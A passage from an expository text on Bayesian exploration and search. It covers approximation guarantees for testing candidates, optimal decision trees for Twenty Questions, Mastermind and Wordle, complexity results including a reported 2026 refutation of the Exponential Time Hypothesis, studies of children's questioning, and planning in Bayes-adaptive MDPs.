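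Guha and Munagala (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, raised the guarantee to essentially one third. They set a penalty of ν for a pick and ν/*T* for each test, so that *T* tests carry the same total penalty as one pick. The upper bound is then 2ν plus the total profit of the plans, and they adjust ν until that profit equals ν, which makes the bound 3ν. A plan's expected payoff is its profit plus its expected penalties, and the run can end in only three ways. If a plan picks its candidate, the penalty for the pick is ν. If the tests run out, their penalties add up to ν. If the agent gets through the whole list without a pick, it has collected every plan's profit, which totals ν. The policy therefore earns at least ν on average, one third of the bound.

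This accounting leaves out the case where the tests run out in the middle of a plan. The agent then picks the candidate it is testing. It loses nothing on average by doing so, because further tests would raise or lower the estimate but would not change its expected value.

Guha shows that this algorithm can get as little as one third of the optimal value. Suppose there are 100 candidates and 100 tests. Each candidate is perfect with probability 0.0002 and otherwise has a quality of 0.0099, and one test reveals which. At the balanced price, picking an untested candidate is slightly better than testing it, so the algorithm picks the first candidate on the list and gets an expected quality of 0.0101. Testing all 100 and picking the best would give 0.0295.

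Guha's own algorithm avoids this by choosing plans that respect the limit on picks and tests together. It runs them in order of payoff per unit of resources used and always achieves at least (1 − *e*⁻²)/2 of the bound, about 0.43. A second algorithm approaches 1 − 1/*e*, about 0.63, when LP × *T* is much larger than the logarithm of *n*/LP. This condition means that the agent has enough tests to expect a worthwhile pick. A long plan may not fit into the tests that remain, so the second algorithm cuts every plan short after *k* tests and replaces the rest with a random draw that picks the candidate as often as the full plan would have. Little is lost, because by then the average result is close to the candidate's true quality. The necessary *k* depends on *T* only through LP, so with a large budget every plan is short compared with the budget, and the agent can finish each one it starts.

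The condition is hard to meet in practice. With 100 candidates and a bound of 0.5, the formulas in the proof give a guarantee better than 0.43 only after tens of millions of tests. The formulas cover the worst case, and the algorithm may do well much earlier, but 0.43 is the better of the two guarantees for ordinary budgets. If one test reveals a candidate completely, the guarantee approaches 0.63 much sooner.

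No algorithm can guarantee more than 0.63 of this bound, as the last row of the needle table shows. With as many tests as candidates, the separate plans test every candidate and pick every perfect one. There is one perfect candidate on average, so the bound is 1. A real agent gets nothing in the 37 per cent of cases with no perfect candidate, and it cannot make up for this by picking two in other cases, so its value is 0.63 even when it plays optimally. Proving a better ratio would require a tighter bound, but the limit does not rule out efficient algorithms that come closer to the optimum itself. If the agent may keep up to *L* candidates, the limit becomes 1 − *L*^*L*/(*L*! *e*^*L*), which is 0.73 for two candidates and 0.82 for five, because good and bad luck average out over more picks.

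### Deciding when to stop testing

So far we have assumed that the agent uses all its tests. If stopping early would save money or time, the agent needs to know how much the remaining tests could improve its final choice. Guha recomputes the upper bound from the current beliefs, with *T* replaced by the number of tests left, and subtracts the highest current estimate. If the difference is at most *r*, the agent can stop, and its expected regret will be at most *r* higher than if it had continued. This holds whatever rule chose the earlier tests. The agent can also check after every test without weakening the guarantee, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test during a trial weakens that test's guarantee.

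Suppose the agent is testing a candidate of known quality 0.6. There are 10,000 others, each perfect with probability 0.001 and otherwise worthless, and a single test of a candidate shows which it is. The agent has 1,000 tests left but can switch candidates only ten times, perhaps because each one takes days to set up. The bound on the possible gain is 0.4 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.004, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.005 should stop. An oracle that knew every candidate's quality would gain almost 0.4 over stopping, since there is nearly always a perfect candidate. An agent that kept testing until its regret against the oracle was small would almost never reach that point. Without the limit on switches, the 1,000 tests would raise the expected quality of the final choice by 0.25, and the bound would rise to 0.4, so the agent should continue.

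A loose bound can only make the agent stop later than it needs to. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the candidates are independent. People who compare AI models usually score them all on the same questions, so a hard question lowers every score. Guha notes that the model does not cover evaluations that share test examples in this way.

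## Finding a hidden word or object by asking questions

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Exactly one candidate is right, and a question such as "Is it alive?" gives information about the whole list at once, whereas testing one of the laboratory's independent compounds gave no information about the others. The answers are always true, so no question needs to be repeated. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) mentions three practical versions: diagnosing a patient's disease, identifying a species, and learning a classification rule by asking for the correct labels of a few examples.

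True answers make the belief state simple. An answer rules out some candidates and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so the belief state is just the set *S* of candidates that are still possible. A policy is then a *decision tree*. The first question is at the root, each answer leads along a branch to the next question, and each branch ends at a single candidate. The *depth* of a candidate is the number of questions the player asks before reaching it, and the optimal policy is the tree with the lowest average depth. In the Bellman equation, the player now minimises a cost:

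$$C(S)=\min_q\Big[\,1+\sum_r P(r\mid S,q)\,C(S_{q,r})\Big],\qquad C(S)=0\ \text{ if only one candidate is left.}$$

Here *S* with subscripts *q*, *r* is the set of candidates in *S* for which question *q* has answer *r*. If questions differ in cost, the cost of *q* replaces the 1.

If the player may ask about any group of candidates, the best tree of questions is easy to find. When the candidates are equally likely, the player should halve the list with each question, so 20 questions can separate 2²⁰ (about a million) objects. When the probabilities are unequal, David Huffman's 1952 method for designing codes gives the best tree. The problem becomes hard when only some questions are available, as with medical tests or a word game in which every guess must be a real word.

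### Eight items and five questions

Suppose there are eight equally likely items, and the player may ask only whether the hidden item is in {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {1,6} or {2,7}. The question about {1,2,3,4} splits the items evenly and yields one full bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can. The question about {1,2,3} yields 0.954 bits. These are the best trees that start with each of them, with the number of questions in brackets:

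```
Start with {1,2,3,4}: 3.25 questions on average

{1,2,3,4}?
├─ yes: {1,2,3}?
│       ├─ no:  item 4 (2)
│       └─ yes: {1,6}?
│               ├─ yes: item 1 (3)
│               └─ no:  {2,7}?  yes: item 2 (4)  no: item 3 (4)
└─ no:  {4,5}?
        ├─ yes: item 5 (2)
        └─ no:  {1,6}?
                ├─ yes: item 6 (3)
                └─ no:  {2,7}?  yes: item 7 (4)  no: item 8 (4)

Start with {1,2,3}: 3.125 questions on average

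{1,2,3}?
├─ yes: {1,6}?
│       ├─ yes: item 1 (2)
│       └─ no:  {2,7}?  yes: item 2 (3)  no: item 3 (3)
└─ no:  {4,5}?
        ├─ yes: {1,2,3,4}?  yes: item 4 (3)  no: item 5 (3)
        └─ no:  {1,6}?
                ├─ yes: item 6 (3)
                └─ no:  {2,7}?  yes: item 7 (4)  no: item 8 (4)
```

The depths add up to 26 in the upper tree and 25 in the lower one. A total of 24 would need an even split at every step, starting with {1,2,3,4}, but the upper tree is the best with that start, so 25 is the minimum. The other three opening questions also lead to a total of 26.

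The even split is a worse first question because none of the other four questions divides either half evenly. Each of them divides {1,2,3,4} into one item and three. The questions {4,5}, {1,6} and {2,7} do the same to {5,6,7,8}, while {1,2,3} does not divide that group at all. The best second question therefore yields only 0.811 bits. After {1,2,3}, the second question yields 0.951 bits on average. The first two questions together yield 1.906 bits in the lower tree and 1.811 in the upper one.

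Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, add up the depths a second way, by counting each question once for every item still possible when the player asks it. The upper tree's total is then 8 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 26, and the lower tree's is 8 + 3 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 25. After the first question, the lower tree has more items left than the upper tree on one answer (5 instead of 4) and fewer on the other (3 instead of 4). Its total is still smaller because {4,5} divides the five items almost evenly.

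### Mastermind

In Mastermind the hidden object is a row of four pegs, each in one of six colours, which makes 1,296 possible codes. The player proposes a code and learns how many pegs have the right colour in the right place and how many have the right colour in the wrong place. The game ends only when the player proposes the correct code, so a player who has already worked out the code must still use a guess to propose it.

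Donald Knuth published a Mastermind strategy in 1977 that picks the guess whose worst answer leaves the fewest codes. It never needs more than five guesses and averages 4.476. In 1993, Kenji Koyama and Tony Lai used exhaustive search to find the lowest possible average, 4.340 guesses (5,625 in total over the 1,296 codes). Their strategy sometimes needs six guesses. A strategy that never needs more than five can achieve a total of 5,626.

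With numbers for colours, the openings compare as follows.

| First guess | Most codes left by any answer | Information in bits | Strategy that uses it | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1122 | 256 | 2.885 | Knuth | 4.476 |
| 1123 | 276 | 3.044 | Optimal | 4.340 |
| 1234 | 312 | 3.057 | Most information at each guess | 4.415 |

As with the eight items, the optimal strategy does not open with the most informative guess. The information rule still needs only 1.7 per cent more guesses than the optimal strategy.

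### Solving Wordle exactly

In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word. Each letter of a guess turns green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if it is absent. The original game had 2,315 possible answers and allowed 12,972 words as guesses.

There are 2²³¹⁵, or about 10⁶⁹⁷, sets of possible answers, too many to compute a value for each. In *An Exact Solution to Wordle*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) start from the full list and compute the value of a set only if some sequence of guesses leads to it. They store each result in case the set comes up again. They used five shortcuts to make this feasible, and the table gives their rough estimates of how much each one saved.

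| Shortcut | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| Precompute which answers fit each guess and colouring (7.3 billion entries) | More than 1,000-fold |
| Drop a guess once a bound shows that it cannot beat the best one so far | 100-fold |
| Use a fixed rule for sets with only one guess left | 10-fold |
| Try words that could still be the answer first | 3-fold |
| Give every set of two words the value 1.5 | 2-fold |

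The bound in the second row holds because, if *k* words are possible, a guess is right with probability at most 1/*k*, and a wrong guess means the player needs at least one more. The average number of guesses is therefore at least 2 − 1/*k*. To evaluate a guess, the program first adds up these bounds for all the sets the guess might leave. It then replaces them with exact values one at a time, starting with the likeliest set, and abandons the guess as soon as the total exceeds that of the best guess so far.

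The search took days on a 64-core computer. The best opening is SALET, with an average of 3.42117 guesses (7,920 guesses over the 2,315 answers). The strategy wins by the third guess for 57.1 per cent of the answers and needs a fifth guess for 3.3 per cent. No strategy can guarantee a win in four. Alex Selby had reported the same opening and average in early 2022.

In the game's hard mode, where each guess must use the green and yellow letters found so far, SALET is again the best opening, averaging 3.508 guesses. The best strategy is easier to compute in this mode, because the list of permitted guesses shrinks as the game goes on, but the game is harder to play. Suppose the player knows that the word ends in IGHT and that FIGHT, EIGHT, RIGHT, MIGHT and SIGHT remain. In hard mode, every guess must end in IGHT, so the player has to try these words in turn, which takes three guesses on average.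 In the normal game, the player can guess FERMS, which cannot be the answer but contains all five missing letters, and then always win on the next guess.

A rule that maximises expected information gain would choose FERMS, which yields 2.32 bits against 0.72 for FIGHT. But the rule does not account for the chance that a guess is the answer. When two words are left, guessing either one yields one bit and takes 1.5 guesses on average, while guessing a third word that tells them apart also yields one bit but always takes two guesses. Published versions of the information rule average about 3.43 to 3.6 guesses, which is from less than 1 per cent to about 5 per cent worse than optimal.

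Researchers disagreed for a long time about the best opening word in Wordle, although many of their programs played well. Bertsimas and Paskov list CRANE, SLATE, ROATE and SOARE among the earlier proposals. Over all 2,315 answers, the second-best opening, REAST, takes only three more guesses in total than the best, SALET. To see how much precision an optimal policy needs, Bertsimas and Paskov added random errors to the exact values of positions three guesses into the game and recomputed the policy from the altered values. With errors of up to 0.1 per cent, none of 25 runs recovered the optimum, and with errors of around 10 per cent, some of the resulting policies could no longer guarantee a win.

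The optimum also depends on the word list, which serves as the prior. The game's list has since grown, and with 3,158 possible answers the best opening is TARSE, which averages 3.55 guesses. In *On Optimal Strategies for Wordle and General Guessing Games*, Cunanan and Thielscher prove theorems that can show a strategy is optimal without exhaustive search.

### A short tree that is hard to find

A decision tree is much smaller than the search that finds it. A question that rules nothing out is useless, so every question in a sensible tree splits the remaining candidates. Such a tree with *n* candidates has at most 2*n* − 1 nodes, which is 4,629 for the original Wordle. *Finding a Winning Strategy for Wordle is NP-complete* (Rosenbaum, 2022) uses this bound to show that a computer can quickly check whether a proposed strategy always wins within a given number of guesses, so the problem is in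 NP. This distinguishes it from exploration in general, where a written-out policy may need an entry for every possible history, and from planning in a world whose hidden state changes.

Finding the strategy is still NP-hard. Lokshtanov and Subercaseaux (2022) prove this even for five-letter words, by turning a known hard problem about networks into a game of Wordle. Every point in the network has exactly four neighbours, and the task is to find the smallest group of points such that every other point is next to a member of the group. Each point becomes a letter with two words. One is the point's letter followed by the letters of its four neighbours, and the other is the point's letter repeated five times. A guess of the first kind tests a point and its neighbours together. The smallest number of guesses that guarantees a win is at least the size of the smallest group, and at most four more.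 A fast algorithm for Wordle would therefore give the size of that group to within four, and even that is NP-hard for large networks.

The result covers a family of games and requires the alphabet to grow with the dictionary. Lokshtanov and Subercaseaux show that the problem takes only polynomial time with a fixed alphabet, because a player who always guesses a still-possible word never needs more guesses than there are letters in the alphabet. This doesn't make the real game easy, since there are about 5 × 10²⁴ sequences of six guesses. Their proof also concerns the worst-case number of guesses, while Bertsimas and Paskov minimised the average.

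### How far a one-step rule can fall behind

The information rule loses about 4 per cent on the eight items and 1.7 per cent in Mastermind, but it can do far worse if the candidates have very unequal probabilities. For example, a patient might be healthy with probability 0.986 and otherwise have one of 14 rare diseases, each with probability 0.001. Three tests detect separate groups of eight, four and two diseases. Two other tests each detect seven diseases, half of every group, and together they cover all 14. There are also tests for single diseases, which the doctor needs only after a positive result.

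Ruling out every disease takes only two tests, which detect seven diseases each. But the test for eight diseases yields 0.067 bits and a test for seven yields 0.060, so the information rule starts with the test for eight. Six diseases remain, and the test that detects four of them yields more information than the others, which detect at most three. Two diseases then remain, and the test that detects both yields more than the tests that detect one each. The rule therefore uses three tests on a healthy patient instead of two. With 2,046 diseases in the same pattern, it would use ten, and the optimum would still be two.

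In this example, choosing tests for a healthy patient is the *set cover* problem, which asks for the fewest available sets that together contain every item on a list. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cover smaller than about ln *n* times the minimum for *n* items. Under the same assumption, therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm for building decision trees with unequal probabilities can guarantee an average number of tests within less than a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

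Simple rules reach that limit to within a constant factor. Zhuo and Nagarajan pick the question that eliminates the most candidates on average per unit of cost, counting each candidate once regardless of its probability. The average cost is then at most 8(1 + ln *n*) times the optimum, for any costs, probabilities and number of possible answers. Earlier methods with a logarithmic guarantee for this general case were more complicated, and Zhuo and Nagarajan estimate that those methods had constants above 100. For the rule that splits the probability most evenly, which for yes-or-no questions is the same as the information rule, the guarantee was a factor of 4 ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the least likely candidate. A single candidate with a probability of one in a billion raises that factor to 83.

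The algorithm in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) chooses questions in batches. It looks for a low-cost set of questions that together break the candidates into small groups, asks them until the remaining group is small enough, and then repeats the process on that group. With equally likely candidates, its average cost is below 7.3 log₂ *n* times the optimum, and its worst-case cost is below 3.65 log₂ *n* times the lowest possible worst case.

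These guarantees are too loose to predict performance on ordinary problems. With 2,315 equally likely candidates, Zhuo and Nagarajan's factor is 70, while the information rule in Wordle comes within a few per cent of optimal. The guarantees also assume that answers are true. If answers can be wrong but errors are independent each time a question is repeated, a known method makes any tree reliable by repeating questions. According to Li and colleagues, a tree that uses *C* questions on average then needs on the order of *C* log *C* log log *C*.

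### Equal probabilities and a refuted hypothesis

The set-cover argument relies on one candidate being far more likely than the rest. No one has proved the logarithmic limit for the case where all candidates are equally likely, all questions count equally, and each question has only a few possible answers. In that case, guaranteeing an approximation factor below 4 is known to be NP-hard.

Li and colleagues narrowed the gap from the other side by proving that the greedy rule, which picks the most even split, asks on average at most 6 log *n*/log *C* times as many questions as the best tree, where *C* is the best tree's average depth. For yes-or-no questions *C* is at least log₂ *n*, so the factor grows a little more slowly than log *n*, as Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom had conjectured in 1999. An older guarantee for yes-or-no questions is ln *n*, and the new one is tighter only if the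 best tree averages more than about 400 questions. With a million candidates and a best average of 1,000 questions, the new factor is 12 and the old one 13.8. A better analysis of the greedy rule could not lower the new bound much, because Li and colleagues also constructed cases in which the rule does almost as badly as the bound allows.

They then used the result to build a slower algorithm with a better guarantee. The algorithm takes a number α between 0 and 1 and runs the greedy rule first. If the greedy tree is deep, the best tree can't be very shallow, and the formula shows that the greedy tree is within a constant factor of it. If the greedy tree is shallow, the algorithm searches exhaustively for the best top part of the tree and repeats the process below it. The final tree is within a factor of about 9/α of the optimum, and the running time is roughly 2 to the power *n*^α. With α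 = 1/2, the factor is about 18 and the time is roughly 2^√*n*.

Li and colleagues concluded that guaranteeing any factor that grows with *n*, however slowly, is not NP-hard if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^*cn* steps for some constant *c* above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. If guaranteeing a growing factor were NP-hard, one could translate 3-SAT into a decision-tree problem of polynomial size and solve it with ever smaller values of α. This would solve 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^o(1)) steps, where o(1) is an exponent that shrinks towards zero, which the hypothesis rules out. Szyfelbein repeated the conclusion on 21 October 2026.

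Within a week, the hypothesis had fallen. OpenAI announced a refutation, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another, which an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For *n* variables, it is 2 to a power that grows like

$$\frac{n\,\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}},$$

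multiplied by a polynomial. This exponent eventually becomes a vanishing fraction of *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the fraction falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no allowance for the unknown constant, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

The conclusion of Li and colleagues still stands because their argument needs a much weaker assumption than the full hypothesis in their abstract. It needs only that 3-SAT has no algorithm with 2^(*n*^o(1)) steps, which is how a footnote in their paper defines the hypothesis. The new result doesn't refute this, because its exponent is larger than *n*^0.99 for all large *n*. Fortnow explains that an algorithm with 2^(*n*^o(1)) steps would give subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP, and that the new result doesn't get close to one.

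The other hardness results in this section do not depend on the hypothesis. Finding an optimal tree and solving Wordle with five-letter words are still NP-hard. The logarithmic limit and the factor of 4 assume only that P ≠ NP, which a faster but still superpolynomial algorithm for 3-SAT would not refute. The results that have lost their support are more precise lower bounds on running times. Fortnow's examples include the claim that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of *n* points takes time that grows as 2 to a power proportional to *n*. Such claims may still be true, but they now need another argument.

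### Children and adults as questioners

Psychologists use Twenty Questions to study how people search for information, and many of these studies compare participants with an "optimal" questioner. "Optimal" usually means choosing the best next question at each step. This produces the best full tree of questions in some games but not in others.

*How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* (Ruggeri and Feufel, 2015) reports an experiment with 53 seven-year-olds, 61 ten-year-olds and 94 adults. Participants asked questions to find a hidden word among 20 on a screen, either animals or professions, and lost a point for each question. Every question was scored by its information gain. If 5 of 15 remaining animals can fly, "Can it fly?" has an information gain of 0.918 bits, while "Is it the dog?" has 0.353. Participants could ask about any feature, so the rules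 allowed them to split the remaining words as evenly as possible each time. This strategy maximizes the information gain at each step and also minimizes the average number of questions, which is 4.4 for 20 words.

People asked better questions when the words were general, such as "dog", than when they were specific, such as "Dalmatian". With general words they needed 5.4 questions on average, about one more than the optimum. Two further experiments traced the advantage to thinking up useful features, as general words did not make people better at choosing features from a list.

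Younger children have the same difficulty. In *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* (Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues, 2021), 125 children aged four to six saw 16 monsters and asked questions to find out which kind turned on a music machine. Half the monsters had dots, each half contained two body shapes, and each shape came in two colours, with two monsters of each colour. Some children heard a list of these patterns, shapes and colours beforehand. They asked about a single colour, the narrowest category, in 62 per cent of their questions, compared with 78 per cent for the other children. The experimenter always answered "no", so lucky guesses could not shorten the game. A child who asked about a pattern, then a shape and then a colour could finish in three questions, while one who asked about colours one by one needed seven. The number of questions is therefore closer to a worst-case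 score than to an average over a prior.

Chai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Preschoolers' information search strategies*, used a game in which children did not have to put questions into words. The 67 children, aged four to six, pointed at pictures of animals and plants to find out which of 14 possible categories, from "animals" down to "owls", existed on a distant planet. The table shows the average number of pictures that the children and two kinds of simulated player asked about.

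| Player | All queries | Up to the point where one category was left | Without any uninformative queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 10.75 | 6.28 | 4.03 |
| Random choice | 7.44 | 7.44 | 4.61 |
| Best next query | 4.44 | 4.44 | 4.44 |

The simulated "optimal" player looks only one query ahead, but here it does as well as a player that plans further. If the 14 categories are equally likely, the Bellman equation gives a minimum average of 62/14 = 4.43 queries, which matches the simulation. The children did worse than random choice mainly because they kept asking questions after they had enough information to identify the solution. More than three quarters of them did this at least once.

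After removing all uninformative queries, Chai and colleagues describe the children as matching the optimal player. The last column is weak evidence for that, because random choice scores almost as well there. The children also had the advantage that the experimenter invited a guess after every query and a correct guess ended the game, whereas the simulated players continued until only one category remained.

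None of these games can show whether people plan ahead, because the best next question is also the first question in an optimal tree of questions. In *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults* (2019), Björn Meder and colleagues designed games where the two differ. Children of about eight and ten searched as efficiently as adults, but both groups mostly chose the question that was best for the next step. In the eight-item game, a player who does this opens with {1,2,3,4} and earns a perfect score for information gain, but needs 0.125 more questions on average than the optimal player.

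## Acting in an environment whose rules are unknown

In the problems so far, the agent could choose almost any option at any step. A doctor can give the next patient either treatment, and a laboratory can test any compound on its list. A robot in an unfamiliar building has less freedom, because it must drive to a room before it can look inside, and it may not be able to get back. Its actions bring information and rewards, as in a bandit problem, but they also determine what it can do next.

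Theorists model the building as a Markov decision process whose state is the agent's position. If the agent knew the probability that each action leads to each next position, it could compute the best action for every position in polynomial time. Otherwise, it must learn these probabilities as it moves.

### Positions and counts

The exact treatment of this problem is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, trace it to a 1967 book by J. J. Martin and a 2002 thesis by M. O. Duff. Its state combines the agent's position with what the agent has observed about the rules. As in the clinical trial, a table of counts is enough to record those observations, with one entry for each combination of position, action and next position.

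A common prior extends the imaginary tosses of the coin example. For each action in each position, the agent starts with α imaginary observations of every possible next position. Suppose there are *S* positions, and the agent has taken action *a* in position *s* a total of *N* times and reached *s*′ on *n* of them. The probability that it will reach *s*′ the next time is then

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n+\alpha}{N+\alpha S}.$$

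With two possible outcomes and α = 1, this is the coin formula. In one test problem with nine positions, Guez and colleagues set α = 1/9. Each next position starts with a probability of 1/9, and observing a result once raises its probability to 0.556. A small α suits environments where actions have nearly predictable results.

With *k* steps left and a table of counts *c*, the Bellman equation is

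$$V_k(s,c)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s',c^{+})\Big],$$

where *c*⁺ is the table after the agent adds one to the entry for the move it has just made.

Even a tiny building has many such tables. Suppose a building has four rooms in a square, with a door between each pair of neighbours. In each room the agent can try either of two doors, and it either gets through or stays where it is. Each door has an unknown chance of opening from each side, so there are eight unknown probabilities. Each step adds one of four possible records (two doors, two results), as each patient did in the two-treatment trial. The table compares the two problems.

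| Steps taken | Possible histories | Belief states, two treatments | Belief states, four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 56 | 528 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 286 | 63,934 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1,771 | 31 million |

For large *t*, the number of belief states after *t* steps grows as *t*³ in the trial and as *t*¹² in the four rooms. An agent with four actions in a grid of 25 cells needs 2,500 counts if it doesn't know which cells are neighbours.

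### What memory is worth

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, use a small search tree to show the value of remembering past observations and to explain why a language model might benefit from backtracking while it reasons. The root leads to two junctions, and each junction leads to two leaves. One of the four leaves, chosen uniformly at random, holds a reward of 1, and the agent can go back up after a failure. A policy that looks only at the current position makes the same choice every time it returns to a junction, so it keeps visiting the same leaf and earns 1/4 on average. A policy that remembers which leaves have failed tries the others and always earns 1. In a tree with *d* levels, counting the root, the first policy earns 1/2^(*d*−1) on average, or about 0.001 for 11 levels.

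The gap is this large because the forgetful policy always makes the same choice. Suppose instead that a forgetful agent tosses a coin at each junction, and that a wrong leaf sends the agent back to the root. With four leaves, it finds the reward within four attempts with probability 0.684. It needs 4 attempts on average, while the agent that remembers needs 2.5. In large trees, memory roughly halves the average number of attempts.

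Random choice wastes more steps when the agent has to walk. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) gives the example of an agent in the middle of a corridor, *x* steps from either end, that knows there is a reward at one end. It learns nothing until it reaches an end. The Bayes-optimal agent walks to one end and turns round if the reward isn't there, which takes 2*x* steps on average. At every step, Thompson sampling draws one of the two possible reward locations at random and moves towards it. The agent therefore wanders back and forth, and needs *x*² steps on average to reach an end and *x*² + *x* to reach the reward. With *x* = 50, that is 2,550 steps instead of 100.

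Changing plans after every pull does no harm in itself in a bandit, but in an environment where the agent moves between positions, changing plans at every step can undo its progress. A known remedy is to sample one environment and follow the policy for that environment for many steps before sampling another.

### The cost of forming a belief

A Bayes-optimal agent must update its beliefs after each observation and plan over the beliefs it may hold later. In the four rooms, updating is trivial because the agent only adds one to a count. In general, updating alone can be intractable.

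Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies an agent that sees one observation and then makes one decision. The possible truths, actions and payoffs are few and fixed. The agent knows how the observation is generated, as a regulator may know a drug trial's design and laboratory procedures, but it has no table of how probable each observation is under each truth. Liu represents the process as a circuit that takes the truth and a string of random bits and outputs the observation. To find one of these probabilities exactly, the agent would in general have to count the random strings that produce the observation, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits.

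If one action is best whatever the truth, the agent can take it. Liu proves that in every other case, no polynomial-time rule always picks the Bayes-optimal action unless P = PP. The class PP contains NP and problems such as deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its possible inputs. The proof builds a process with only two possible observations. After one of them, the agent's belief falls on one side of the boundary between two actions if the circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, and on the other side if not. Finding the optimal action therefore solves the circuit problem.

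Settling for a good action instead of the best one does not always make the computation tractable. Suppose there are two equally likely truths, each with its own right action, and that the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0.2. An agent that ignores the observation and always takes the same action gets at least 20 per cent of the best achievable reward. Liu proves that no polynomial-time rule can guarantee a larger share after every observation, unless P = NP. Averaged over observations, the fixed action gets 60 per cent, and no polynomial-time rule can guarantee more, under a stronger assumption that some cryptographic systems also rely on.

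Simulation helps if the number of possible observations is small. The agent runs the process many times under each possible truth and uses how often each one produces what it saw in place of the exact probabilities. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of possible observations. The guarantee then holds with high probability and on average over observations, so the agent may still draw the wrong conclusion from a rare one. Liu's results concern the worst processes of each size, and many processes are easy. In the clinical trial, for example, a simple formula gives every probability.

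### The cost of planning over beliefs

Planning can be hard even when updating the belief takes no computation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning is PSPACE-hard for an agent that knows the rules but cannot fully see the state it is in. They also showed that, even after unlimited advance computation, an agent with polynomial time and memory for each decision most likely cannot follow an optimal policy.

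*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) describes the game behind such proofs. The game has a list of conditions, each involving a few yes-or-no variables. The player and chance take turns setting the variables, and the player tries to make every condition hold at the end. In the planning version, chance secretly picks one condition at the start, and the agent is rewarded if that condition holds. The agent doesn't know which condition was picked, so it must try to satisfy them all. Its best value for each variable can depend on all of chance's earlier moves, and the number of possible sequences of those moves doubles with each one.

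Finding an approximately optimal policy is also hard, even in the simpler version where the agent sets all the variables itself. With *m* conditions, Lusena and colleagues make the agent play *m*² rounds, each with a freshly drawn condition, and one failure ends the game without a reward. If some setting satisfies every condition, the agent can always win. If none does and there are ten conditions, it passes each round with probability at most 0.9 and all 100 rounds with probability at most 0.00003. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1 per cent of the optimal value could be used to distinguish these cases, which is NP-hard. For the full game, where chance also sets variables, they prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the optimal value to within a constant factor only if P = PSPACE. For the laboratory with many independent candidates, by contrast, a fast policy could guarantee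 43 per cent of the optimum.

### When the hidden truth never changes

A learner's problem looks easier than the general one, because the unknown rules stay the same. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) examined this case in *MOMDPs*, using the management of the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia. Four experts each supplied a model of how the population would respond to four possible measures. The manager can see the state of the population but doesn't know which expert's model is correct, and the correct model never changes.

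Chadès and colleagues prove that such problems are still PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon. Their proof uses a game like Twenty Questions with ambiguous answers. Each answer stands for a group of candidates, the groups overlap, and the player hears a random one of the groups that contain the truth. Because of the overlap, the same candidate can appear on many branches of the tree of questions, and the tree can grow exponentially, whereas it stays small when answers are unambiguous, as in Wordle. The problem is hard even though the agent doesn't move around and nothing hidden changes.

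The approximation result does not transfer directly, because the construction by Lusena and colleagues draws a new hidden condition in every round. It does if the fixed truth is a list of *k* conditions, one for each round, drawn at random before the game. Passing the first round then gives the agent information about only the first condition. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish a set of conditions that one setting can satisfy completely from a set in which no setting satisfies much more than 7/8 of them. In the second case, the agent passes all *k* rounds with probability about (7/8)^*k*, which is 0.26 for ten rounds and 0.07 for twenty. For any fixed *k*, the number of possible lists grows only polynomially with the number of conditions. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a learner any fixed share of the optimal value.

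These results apply only when the number of candidate environments can grow. With two candidates, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, which a program can cover with a grid in steps of 0.01. With ten, an equally fine grid has about 4 trillion points. The exact methods that Chadès and colleagues tried also slowed down quickly as the horizon grew. On the finch problem, with two population states and four models, a standard exact solver took 349 seconds for a horizon of five steps, and a version that used the fact that the population is visible took 107. On a larger problem, with 81 population states and two models, an approximate solver adapted in the same way took 19 seconds, against 423 for the ordinary version. Peron (2017), in *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems*, still described convergence as very slow for all but trivial problems.

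### Conditions that make planning easier

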